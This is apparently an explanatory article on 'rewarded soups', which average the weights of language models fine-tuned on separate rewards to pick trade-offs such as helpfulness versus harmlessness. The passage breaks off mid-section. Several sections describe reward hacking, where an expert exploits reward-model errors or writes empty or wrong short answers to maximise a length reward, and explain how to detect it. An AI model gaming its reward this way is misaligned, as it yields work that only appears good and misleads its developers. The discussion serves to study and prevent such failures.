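# Rewarded soups: merging models fine-tuned on separate rewards to choose among alignment trade-offs

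## What a rewarded soup is and what it is for

A rewarded soup is a family of AI models made by averaging. A developer trains several copies of one model, each to do well by a different standard, and then takes a weighted average of the copies' internal numbers (their weights). For a chat assistant, the standards might be helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Changing the proportions of the average gives a model with a different balance between these standards, without further training. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named the method.

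The method addresses a common conflict in building chat assistants, which is that people judge a reply by several standards, and improving it by one often makes it worse by another. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how thieves steal cars. A model at the harmless extreme refuses, while one at the helpful extreme lists the methods and adds advice on protecting the car. The better reply depends partly on who is asking. Children need a very safe assistant, while chemists already know the hazards of their work and mostly want the help.

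People differ on more ordinary matters too. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated the tastes of people who use Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous replies to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. The average user slightly prefers a reply with a table, but 42% of users would prefer the same reply without one, and 46% dislike emoji. If each user had to pick one of ten well-known models for everything, the best pick for 53% of them would differ from the best pick for the average user. These figures come from a statistical model that treats every vote as independent, so some of the spread may be one person wanting different things on different days. The differences also go beyond formatting. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil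 and India chose between replies that expressed different values, and there was substantial disagreement within all five countries.

A developer who trains one model in one run has to settle all this beforehand, and settle it the same way for everyone.

### Training on one reward

A language model is a policy, a rule that turns a prompt into probabilities over possible replies. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine the rule. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model learns to predict text. Developers then adjust the weights further, which is called fine-tuning.

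In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes the language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer collects human judgments about which of two replies is better and uses them to train a reward model, a second network that scores a reply to a given prompt. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

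The final step has a safeguard built in. The algorithm maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and replies, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart. The number β sets the price of moving, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its start.

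The penalty is used because a reward only approximates what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that training on the learned reward alone may produce a policy that exploits the reward model's errors. For example, Zhong and colleagues used a conciseness reward, a simple formula that scores shorter replies higher. A model trained on that reward alone could score very well by answering every question with one word.

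### Several rewards and one balance

The usual way to combine several rewards is to add them up, weighting each by how much the user cares about it. The weights form a preference vector μ and are non-negative numbers that sum to one. If a model's average scores are R₁, R₂ and so on, its utility for that user is μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ + … . Here are four imaginary models with two scores each, and their utility for three users.

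| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Utility, μ = (0.7, 0.3) | Utility, μ = (0.5, 0.5) | Utility, μ = (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each user has a different best model. No user should choose D, because B scores higher on both rewards. A, B and C form the Pareto front of this set, meaning that switching from one of them to another raises one reward only by lowering the other. For a real system, the front is the set of all attainable score combinations where neither reward can be raised without lowering the other.

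Maximizing a weighted sum can miss parts of the front. A fifth model scoring 4.5 for helpfulness and 6.5 for harmlessness would be on the front, since none of the others matches it on both rewards. But no μ would select it, because either B or C always has a higher weighted total. Someone who wanted the most harmless model scoring at least 4 for helpfulness would choose this one, so no preference vector represents that preference.

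### Why leave the choice until after training

Training on a weighted sum of rewards requires choosing the weights μ before training. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give five reasons why they think this is a bad way to work.

Their first complaint is that the process is partly guesswork. An engineer guesses some weights, trains, looks at the behaviour, changes the weights and stops when the result seems acceptable, which can be far from the best available. They cite two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining the aims, and some of the resulting controllers were better than the original.

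The second reason is that whoever sets the weights is deciding for the people who will live with the outcome, and the effect of a weight is hard to foresee. Doubling the reward for electricity in a power system, for example, does not double the electricity. For a reservoir, Hayes and colleagues would rather show the government what each policy achieves and let it choose.

A single total score explains little about a decision. If a household robot breaks a vase, it is more useful to learn that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5% than that it would have lowered the robot's score by 3.451 points. Some preferences also do not fit a weighted sum, as with the fifth model above. And when people change their minds, a model with a fixed balance needs retraining.

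Rame and colleagues adopt most of this argument and apply it to language models, where the reward comes from human labellers who often disagree. According to their conference slides, labellers agree only about 65% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels learns a compromise that nobody chose. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from carelessness, so the figure probably overstates how much the labellers' values differ, but carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

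The argument's points about blind guessing and changing minds carry over well to rewarded soups, since a developer can look at many balances before picking one and can pick again later. The point about who decides carries over only partly, because users may get to set the balance, but the developer still decides which rewards exist. A user who cares about something no reward measures has no setting for it. The objection to weighted sums also applies, at least in theory, because the optimality argument that Rame and colleagues give assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of the training rewards. However, they report that averaging helped on some image-captioning metrics that no such sum can express.

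One argument against giving users so much choice is that personalised models might reinforce their biases and narrow what they read. Rame and colleagues accept this concern and favour personalisation within bounds, perhaps set by carefully inspected rewards.

### The cost of one run per balance

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) already lets developers postpone the choice among trade-offs. In its standard form, the developer picks a grid of preference vectors, each of which assigns a weight to every reward, and trains a separate model on the weighted sum of rewards for each vector. The developer keeps all the models and, once a user's preference is known, serves the one that scores highest under it.

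The trouble is the number of models. Small changes in preference can change the best policy a good deal, so the grid has to be fine. With N rewards and steps of 1/k, it has

(k + N − 1)! / ( k! (N − 1)! )

points. Two rewards in steps of 0.1 give 11 points, and Zhong and colleagues did train 11 separate models for one such comparison. Three rewards in steps of 0.2 give 21, and five rewards in the same steps give 126. Every point is a full reinforcement learning run on a large model, and every resulting model takes up storage.

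### The recipe

A rewarded soup needs training runs only at the corners of that grid, where one reward has all the weight. Averaging the parameters of the resulting models produces the models for the points in between. The method of Rame and colleagues has three steps.

1. Train the experts. Start from one model that has already been through pretraining and instruction fine-tuning, and make N copies. Fine-tune each copy on its own reward. The results are N experts, whose weights are θ₁, θ₂ and so on.
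2. Average their weights. Choose merging coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and so on, one per expert, and compute the merged model

   θ(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1.

The rewarded soup is the set of all models that this formula gives as λ varies. To select λ, you can try several settings on sample prompts, score the replies, and keep the setting that does best for the user in question, which involves running models but no training.

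The preference vector μ describes what a user wants, while the merging coefficients λ describe how a developer built the model. The formula doesn't require the two to be equal, though setting λ equal to μ is a natural first guess, and Rame and colleagues found it close to optimal in one captioning experiment. A user who gives conciseness a fifth of the importance may be best served by a model with more or less than a fifth of the concise expert in it.

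Take a developer with a helpful expert, a harmless expert and a concise expert. For a general assistant the developer might try λ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose one particular weight in the network is 0.50 in the helpful expert, 0.38 in the harmless one and 0.42 in the concise one. In the merged model it becomes

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.448,

and the same sum, with the same three coefficients, gives every other weight. For a children's homework helper the developer might shift to λ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and that weight becomes 0.412. The merged model is the same size as a single expert and costs the same to run. The developer has paid for three training runs, where MORL on the grid with steps of 0.2 would have needed 21.

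Averaging the experts' weights usually produces a working model if the experts share a starting point and have not moved far from it. This is not guaranteed, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, non-linear way, and the average of two good settings could easily be a bad one. In one of the first tests, Rame and colleagues trained two copies of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to summarise news, one with a reward that favoured complete summaries and the other with a reward that favoured factual ones. Moving λ from one expert to the other gave a series of models with scores close to those of separate MORL runs.

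### From model soups to rewarded soups

Weight averaging predates rewarded soups. When developers fine-tuned a model many times with different hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as its learning rate), they usually kept the run with the best validation score and discarded the rest. In *Model soups* (March 2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of the runs instead.

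In one experiment, Wortsman and colleagues used 72 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP. The best single version correctly classified 80.38% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, and an equal average of all 72 scored 79.97%. They also made a "greedy" soup by going through the versions from best to worst and keeping each one in the average only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. This soup scored 81.03%. Its gain over the best single version was larger on five collections of images that differ from the training data, where average accuracy rose from 47.83% to 50.75%.

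The runs averaged in an ordinary model soup all pursue the same objective. They differ in their settings and in random variation, and averaging evens out these differences to give one better model. In a rewarded soup, the settings stay fixed and the objective changes from run to run. A model soup usually gives its ingredients equal coefficients, because the developer wants a single model that does well on one measure of success. A rewarded soup has no single measure, so its coefficients remain adjustable until somebody states a preference. Rame and colleagues checked on image captioning that an ordinary model soup does not offer this choice among trade-offs, and found that the two kinds of averaging can be combined to get the benefits of both.

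*Rewarded soups* appeared in June 2023 and was published at NeurIPS later that year. In October 2023, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues) applied the same averaging to preferences that users declare. It used three pairs of opposites: replies for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, brief or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one from each pair, and the developer averages the three matching experts, so six experts cover eight combinations. The saving is small with three pairs but grows quickly as pairs are added. Ten pairs would need 20 experts to cover 1,024 combinations.

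Jang and colleagues present their work as an extension of the earlier paper, which they say mostly dealt with reward models trained on the same data. This view has some merit, since for several of the text tasks in *Rewarded soups*, the reward models all scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Experts trained on such similar rewards probably differ less than a friendly expert and an unfriendly one, so the personal preferences were a harder test of the idea.

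AI companies have since adopted the merging of separately trained specialists, mostly to combine many skills in one final model rather than to choose among trade-offs. Lambert cites Cohere's Command A as an example. By 2026 a number of developers were instead combining skills by distillation, in which a single student model learns from several specialist teachers. Kimi K3 had nine teachers and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Both methods give users one finished model. A developer who wants a rewarded soup has to keep the experts, because each new balance requires averaging their weights again.

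## Choosing the rewards and training one expert for each

A developer trains every expert from the same starting checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and changes only the reward. Because the prompts, algorithm and settings stay fixed, differences between the experts come from the rewards, apart from chance. Rame and colleagues did this in every task they tried. Before merging, the developer should score each expert on all the rewards, including those it wasn't trained on, because training on one reward often affects performance on the others.

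The starting checkpoint should already be good at the task. For example, to teach a simulated humanoid to run, Rame and colleagues first trained one policy on a standard reward for speed with a small penalty for effort. They then fine-tuned one copy on speed alone and another with the effort penalty increased tenfold.

### Two configurations

For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B and tuned it on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. They trained the experts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) used much the same procedure on a newer model to make experts for a more elaborate kind of merging.

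Both groups trained LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters instead of the full model. A LoRA adapter is a small trainable update added to a frozen weight matrix. A feed-forward matrix in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. A rank-64 adapter for it is the product of two matrices, 4,096 × 64 and 64 × 11,008, which together have about one million entries.

| Setting | Rame and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
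|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA-7B, tuned on Alpaca | LLaMA-2-7B, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Adapter | LoRA, scaling constant 16, dropout 0.05 | LoRA, rank 64, scaling constant 128, dropout 0.05 |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for summaries, otherwise 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch | 128 | gradients accumulated over 4 or 8 steps |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 for summaries, otherwise 0.2 | initially 0.05 for summaries, 0.1 for safety questions, 0.2 for the assistant |
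| Passes over the prompts | 2 for news summaries, otherwise 1 | 3 for summaries, 5 for safety questions, 1 for the assistant |
| Compute | 4,000 GPU-hours (RTX A6000) | 152 GPU-hours (B200) |

The two compute figures are hard to compare. The 4,000 hours probably cover all five of the 2023 language tasks, including the MORL runs used for comparison, and the hardware was much slower. The 152 hours cover only the experts. Excluding five hours of supervised fine-tuning per task, each expert took about 10 GPU-hours for the safety questions, 15 for summaries and 24 for the assistant. That is little enough compute to make retraining an expert practical if the first attempt goes wrong.

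Replies in the 2023 experiments were only 16 to 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which limits what we can learn from them about chat assistants. That length is enough for a one-sentence summary, but a proper answer to a technical question usually takes more, so the scores on technical questions mostly reflect how an answer begins.

Kong and colleagues used three tasks. The smallest, Beaver, has 9,998 training prompts and uses a helpfulness reward and a competing safety reward on questions where a helpful answer may do harm. The assistant task has 106,694 prompts and uses rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The summary task has 39,435 prompts and uses the same two summary reward models as Rame and colleagues, plus a third.

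### Picking rewards that differ

Training an expert on a reward helps only if the starting model can still improve on that reward. For image captioning, Rame and colleagues started from a network already trained on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with human-written ones. More training on CIDEr improved neither CIDEr nor the other metrics, so they used the starting network as the CIDEr expert.

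The rewards should also differ enough to justify separate runs, which is hard to judge from their names. Among the captioning metrics, BLEU4 and ROUGE were fairly similar, while training on METEOR worsened the scores on the others. Sometimes training on one reward helps with another, but not the reverse. Rame and colleagues trained an image generator on two models of aesthetic taste, ava and cafe. The ava expert also scored better on cafe, but the cafe expert scored poorly on ava.

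A reward's label can also be misleading. The third summary reward of Kong and colleagues is supposed to measure how close a summary is in meaning to its source, but it uses a general OpenAssistant reward model that Rame and colleagues had used to judge whether an assistant's answer was adequate. A developer can catch some of these problems before training by scoring a few hundred of the starting model's replies with every candidate reward and checking how the scores correlate.

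Rame and colleagues expect directly opposed rewards to make the experts differ more and the merged models less reliable. They tried adding a reward for images that a detector classifies as safe. This reward conflicts with image quality because lower-quality images set off the detector less often, so an expert could raise its safety score by generating worse images. With this reward added, the soup did worse than joint training.

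Most of the 2023 language experiments did not test this, since the reward models for three of the five tasks (technical answers, film reviews and the assistant) all scored general answer quality. The assistant task used prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, but none of its four reward models scored harmlessness separately. Only the two summary tasks paired different qualities, completeness and factual accuracy, and a good summary can have both. So the success of those soups is only weak evidence that averaging can handle a real conflict, such as between answering a dangerous question and refusing it.

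The opposed preferences in *Personalized Soups* are an easier test than they look, because Jang and colleagues never averaged two opposites, such as the friendly expert and the unfriendly one. Conflict could still arise across the three pairs of preferences, for instance between brevity and the detail that a PhD student might want. Beaver is a more direct test because its two rewards often favour different answers to the same question.

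Jang and colleagues also had to build rewards for traits that no existing reward model measured. They used a larger model to write replies with and without the trait, and GPT-4 to choose the better of two replies that were both meant to have it. Training on these close comparisons alone produced a reward model that was less robust during PPO. They got better results by adding a neutral reply and one with the opposite trait, and training the reward model to rank both below the replies meant to have the trait. This makes sense because a policy in training produces many replies that lack the trait, so the reward model needs training examples of such replies.

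### How far each expert moves

The training objective from the previous section, reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

An ideal expert multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's score, r. This factor depends only on r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

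Suppose the starting model gives two replies equal probability and their scores differ by 0.1. With β = 0.2, the ideal expert makes the better reply e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times as likely as the other. If the reward model used a scale ten times larger, the factor would be e^5 ≈ 148. Two experts trained with the same β therefore move similar distances from the starting model only if their rewards have a similar spread. Real training stops well before the exact solution, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect how far each expert moves.

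It is sensible to put the rewards on a common scale before training, for example by dividing each by the standard deviation of its scores on the starting model's replies. Rame and colleagues rescaled their image rewards so that, among the images they kept for training, the lowest score was 0 and the average was 1. Differences in scale are a bigger problem when one training run adds up several rewards. When Jang and colleagues trained a model on all their preferences at once for comparison, one reward model covering all the preferences worked better than several separate ones. They suspected that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale. Rewarded soups avoid adding up rewards during training, but differences in scale can still make some experts move further from the starting model than others.

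This matters because an expert that has moved much farther than the others can dominate the average. In the previous section's example, one weight was 0.50 in the helpful expert, 0.38 in the harmless one and 0.42 in the concise one. Suppose it was 0.40 in the starting model, so the experts moved it by +0.10, −0.02 and +0.02. With equal coefficients of one third, the harmless and concise experts' changes cancel out, and the whole change comes from the helpful one. If this happens across most of the network, equal coefficients give a model shaped mainly by the helpful expert.

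The developer can check for this by subtracting the starting weights from each expert's weights and comparing the sizes of the differences. The developer can also measure each expert's KL divergence from the starting model on the same prompts, because a small change in weights sometimes changes the replies a lot. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the experts differ too much, the merged model may do badly on every objective. If one expert has moved much further from the starting model than the others, the simplest remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint of it. Retraining with a larger β is slower but gives more control.

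Longer training also moves the experts farther, which could eventually ruin the averages. To test this, Rame and colleagues doubled the training, from two passes to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captioning, and merged the experts at several points along the way. The fronts remained good throughout.

Rewarded soups concludes that a shared starting point is the only condition for merging to work. The test is too limited to establish this, because it covered only two tasks and one doubling of training length, and in the summary task the KL penalty and the adapters both limited how far the experts could move from that starting point. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own explanation that opposed rewards cause trouble by pushing the experts too far apart. A more careful reading is that these two training runs were far from the point where averaging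 breaks down, and that a developer has some room to train for longer.

### The algorithm and the adapters

The recipe does not depend on PPO. For captioning, Rame and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. For image generation, they generated and scored 10,000 images once, rather than in a repeated loop, then fine-tuned on the better-scoring half, giving more weight to images with higher scores.

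Reinforcement learning did help in one direct comparison, where models had to find the object in a picture that a phrase describes. There were separate experts for small, medium and large objects. Soups of experts trained with reinforcement learning did clearly better than soups of experts trained only to imitate the correct answers for each size.

For language models, a common alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. It usually takes less compute and is easier to run than PPO, and its own β has the same role. For a soup, the developer needs a set of labelled pairs for every criterion. The developer also still needs a way to score replies in order to check the experts and choose the coefficients, so DPO saves less here than in ordinary fine-tuning.

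Whether to train adapters or full weights depends mostly on the available compute. Rame and colleagues trained adapters for language, about 10% of the weights for image generation, and the whole network for finding objects and for answering questions about pictures. For captioning, they tried both a partly frozen network and a fully trainable one. Merging worked in all of these cases, but their evidence covers large language models with fully trained weights less well.

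Adapters reduce the memory needed to keep many experts. In Kong and colleagues' setup, the base model takes about 14 GB and each expert adds 0.19 GB, whereas each fully trained copy would add another 14 GB. They use the same adapter rank, scaling constant and dropout as *LiNeS* (2024), an earlier paper on merging that included a rewarded soup of summary experts.

### How an expert goes wrong

Conciseness is an easy reward to get wrong. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained experts for mathematical reasoning from a model with about 30 billion weights. They measured conciseness with the formula

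S = 1 − 0.5 · L / (16,384 + L)

where L is the length of the reply in tokens. A solution of 16,384 tokens scores 0.75. An empty reply scores 1, the highest score possible, so an expert trained on S alone would have every reason to write almost nothing. To prevent this, they paid the conciseness expert only for correct answers and gave wrong ones zero. On three sets of competition problems, that expert used fewer tokens than the starting model and got the same share right, 71.1%.

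In the same experiments, a model was trained on the plain length score added to rewards for correctness and reasoning quality. Its average solution shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and its accuracy fell to 55.9% even though it was still rewarded for correct answers. For an expert trained only on the length score, the KL penalty would have been the only limit on this shortening.

Other developers have used the same fix. *HMPO* (2026) gives no length reward to wrong or empty replies, because a simple length penalty leads to short, incorrect replies. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also rewards conciseness only when the answer is correct. However, this fix only works when a program can check the answers. For open-ended chat, a developer might instead require a minimum score from a general quality reward model, which in effect trains the expert on a mix of rewards.

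Even a length reward given only to correct answers can do harm. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on Metis-1.6, analyses one that gives a correct answer 1 point if it is no longer than the median correct answer to that prompt, 0.5 if it is longer, and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. If three of eight attempts are short and correct, three are long and correct, and two are wrong, the average is 4.5/8 ≈ 0.56, so training makes the long correct answers less likely. When half the correct answers are short, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the attempts are correct. The expert therefore learns to cut its reasoning on the problems it can already solve, and the damage may not show in its accuracy on those problems until much later.

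Scoring every expert on every reward catches many of these faults. Here are the scores of the four experts that Jang, Campos and Qi trained for their larger experiment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct answers | Valid reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.643 | 0.785 |
| Reasoning expert | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.661 | 0.630 | 0.792 |
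| Verification expert | 0.743 | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.561 | 0.760 |
| Efficiency expert | 0.629 | 0.688 | 0.501 | 0.783 | 0.840 |
| Conciseness expert | 0.711 | 0.769 | 0.583 | 0.673 | 0.813 |

All four experts improved on their own rewards, but the efficiency expert, which was trained to avoid dead ends in its reasoning, lost eight percentage points of accuracy, and its verification score fell from 0.650 to 0.501. A developer who looked only at each expert's own reward would miss these losses. The efficiency expert is also more concise than the conciseness expert. Given these results, a developer might retrain the efficiency expert with a condition on correctness, or decide that efficiency and conciseness are too similar to need separate experts.

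The verification expert reasons slightly better than the reasoning expert, but each expert was trained only once, so this could be luck. *Bone Soups* (2025) also found that the expert trained on a reward does not always score highest on it. In its experiments, PPO was less stable with a single reward than with several, possibly because several reward models can offset one another's mistakes.

Cross-scoring will miss a fault that none of the rewards measures. Reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model, usually produces this kind of fault. To detect it, the developer needs a judge that wasn't used in training. *UMM-RM* (2025) plots the training reward next to the score from a separate, "gold" reward model. If the training reward keeps rising while the gold score levels off or falls, the expert has started to exploit the reward model, and an earlier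 checkpoint is probably better. Kong and colleagues had a language model judge replies to Beaver's test prompts and found that it agreed closely with their reward models, which is some reassurance for that task.

The prompts used to choose a checkpoint should be separate from those used for the final evaluation. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the same 50 prompts they later used to compare methods. This probably made their experts look a little better than they were.

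It also helps to read the replies. Kong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to hack a computer network. When only safety counts, their system gives a one-line refusal citing content policy. With equal weight on helpfulness, it still refuses but points the user to legitimate resources on network security. The bare refusal scores 0.79 for safety and 0.30 for helpfulness, while the longer reply scores 0.74 and 0.65. The safety reward is slightly higher for the bare refusal, so the training has not gone wrong. But a developer who sees an expert lose that much helpfulness for so little added safety may want to change the reward before merging.

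## Averaging the weights, and why it can work

The merging formula from the first section is a weighted average of the experts' weights. An equivalent form starts from θ₀, the weights that all the experts had before their separate training:

θ(λ) = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

The two forms agree because the coefficients sum to one. In this form, merging adds a fraction λᵢ of each expert's change to the starting model. For the weight in the running example, which started at 0.40, λ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.448, as before.

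A uniform average of n experts therefore keeps only 1/n of a change that just one expert made, but if all the experts made the same change, the average keeps it in full.

A model that keeps only a third of an expert's weight change can get more than a third of the improvement in reward. Suppose the reward rises along a quadratic curve from the starting model to a peak at the expert. A model that goes a fraction t of the way gets 1 − (1 − t)² of the improvement, which is 75% for a half, 56% for a third and 36% for a fifth. This assumes that the other experts' changes neither help nor hurt that reward. For image captioning, Rame and colleagues averaged five networks uniformly, with the starting network as the CIDEr expert. The result kept only a fifth of each of the other four networks' changes, but it beat the starting network on every metric except CIDEr.

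### Averaging adapters

LoRA adapters are easy to average incorrectly. An adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and changes a frozen weight matrix by (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is the scaling constant. The merging formula requires averaging the products BA, rather than B and A separately. For two experts, this average is λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂, omitting the factor α/r.

It is tempting to average the stored matrices instead, because the result is another small adapter of rank r. But this gives a different model. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which merges two adapters for a model that grades replies, includes the algebra. Multiplying the averaged matrices gives

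λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

With λ = 0.5, each expert's change gets a weight of one quarter instead of one half. The rest of the weight goes to cross terms, which combine one expert's B with the other's A, although no training run fitted those matrices to each other. More experts make this worse. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) covers the general case of a server that averages adapters from many devices. With m adapters, every product gets a weight of 1/m². With three experts, each expert's change would get a weight of one ninth, as would each of the six cross terms.

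In an extreme case, averaging the factors separately can erase a change that both adapters make. Suppose two rank-1 adapters both raise a weight by 0.10, but one stores the change as 0.5 × 0.2 and the other as (−0.5) × (−0.2). Averaging the products gives the correct 0.10, but averaging the factors gives 0 × 0 = 0.

The two methods agree if the adapters have the same A, because A then factors out of the sum. Adapters normally start with a random A and with B at zero, so giving all the experts the same random start probably helps. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) ran the same training twice with different random seeds. The adapters from the two runs changed the output in almost the same main direction (similarity 0.99), but the main input directions they responded to were nearly unrelated (0.07), which the researchers attribute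 to the random A. Averaging the products still worked well, with a loss only 0.004 higher at the midpoint.

The correct average of n adapters of rank r can have a rank of up to nr, as *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) notes, so it usually does not fit into one adapter of the original rank. *Latent Merger* (2026) compares merging methods, including one that compresses the average back to rank r with a truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the closest matrix of a given rank. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the factors and adds the resulting error to the frozen weights, which makes the total exact.

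| Method | Exact? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add the averaged products to the full weights | Yes | A full-size model for each balance, with no extra work per token |
| Keep all the adapters loaded, each scaled by its λ | Yes | n adapters in memory and some extra work per token |
| Compress the averaged products to rank r | No, but as close as rank r allows | One small adapter, with a new decomposition for each balance |
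| Average the factors | No | One small adapter and almost no computation |
| Average the factors and correct the frozen weights | Yes | One small adapter and a changed full-size matrix for each balance |

While a developer is still trying out balances for a soup, it helps to keep all the adapters loaded, because changing the balance then means changing only n numbers. Three of the rank-64 adapters from the previous section add only about 6% to the multiplications for a feed-forward matrix. Once the developer has settled on a balance, adding the products to the full weights removes this extra computation.

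### The two working hypotheses

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network, even when both compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its output always equals x. Swapping the two units puts the weights in different positions, but the network still outputs x. If we average the two versions, each weight becomes the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

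Large networks have very many such rearrangements, and two networks trained from scratch generally end up with different ones. Linear mode connectivity means that all the models on the straight line between two networks perform well. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), it typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once researchers account for the rearrangements. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes it as common when the networks' units have been aligned first or when the networks shared the early part of their training.

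Rewarded soups depend on shared training. The experts share pretraining and instruction tuning, and differ only in a short final phase of fine-tuning on separate rewards. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes this shared training as a reason to expect that fine-tuned models can be averaged, but not a guarantee.

Rame and colleagues are open about relying on an empirical regularity, and they state it as two "working hypotheses". The connectivity hypothesis extends the usual idea to several rewards. For every reward Rₖ and every choice of λ,

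Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

In words, a merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. If one expert scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 3 and 8, the model made by averaging their weights equally must score at least 5.5 on both.

The Pareto hypothesis is that the soup covers the whole Pareto front, meaning that for every attainable combination of rewards that no other model beats, some λ gives a merged model with those rewards. "Attainable" here means by fine-tuning with the same procedure, since better data or a better algorithm could always achieve higher rewards. If the hypothesis is true and a user's utility is a weighted sum of the rewards, the soup contains the best model for that user.

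The Pareto hypothesis is much stronger than the connectivity hypothesis. In the first section's table, model B scored 6 on both rewards. A soup whose midpoint scored 5.5 on both would satisfy the connectivity hypothesis but still be worse than B on each. Something similar happened when Rame and colleagues trained three experts to find small, medium and large objects. The uniform average of the three performed only as well as the starting model.

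The connectivity hypothesis is also easier to test, because it only involves the experts and their averages. Rame and colleagues found that it held in each of their main experiments. The merged models' text changes gradually too. For one news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the expert rewarded for completeness wrote a detailed sentence that was cut off by the length limit, and the expert rewarded for factual accuracy wrote "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The averaged models wrote grammatical text that generally became less detailed as λ moved towards the accuracy expert.

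Nobody knows the true Pareto front of a large model, so Rame and colleagues could only test the Pareto hypothesis against models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. They found at least one exception, in captioning. Averaging the two experts with a third model, trained on an equal mix of both rewards, gave a better front than averaging the experts alone, so the original soup had missed some attainable combinations of rewards.

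Experts trained with different algorithms might be harder to connect. Nikolich and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics problems with several methods and reported a sharp barrier between a model trained with DPO and one trained by reward-weighted imitation. This evidence is weak. They measured how strongly a model predicted the final answer without first writing out its reasoning, which penalises the DPO model because it usually reasons at length. The losses they list along the path (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) also rise to the DPO model's own loss without peaking in between, and that model was the most accurate of the six in their main comparison. It is still safest to train every expert with the same algorithm, as the basic recipe does.

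### The quadratic model

Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses approximately hold in a simplified setting. They treat each reward as a quadratic function of the weights, which is reasonable near the starting model because any smooth function is roughly quadratic over a small enough region. They also assume that each expert maximizes its own reward. Each reward is then shaped like a rounded hill with its expert at the top. This shape always satisfies the connectivity hypothesis, because the hill's surface lies above any straight line drawn between two points on it.

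In the simplest case, each reward falls off equally fast in every direction:

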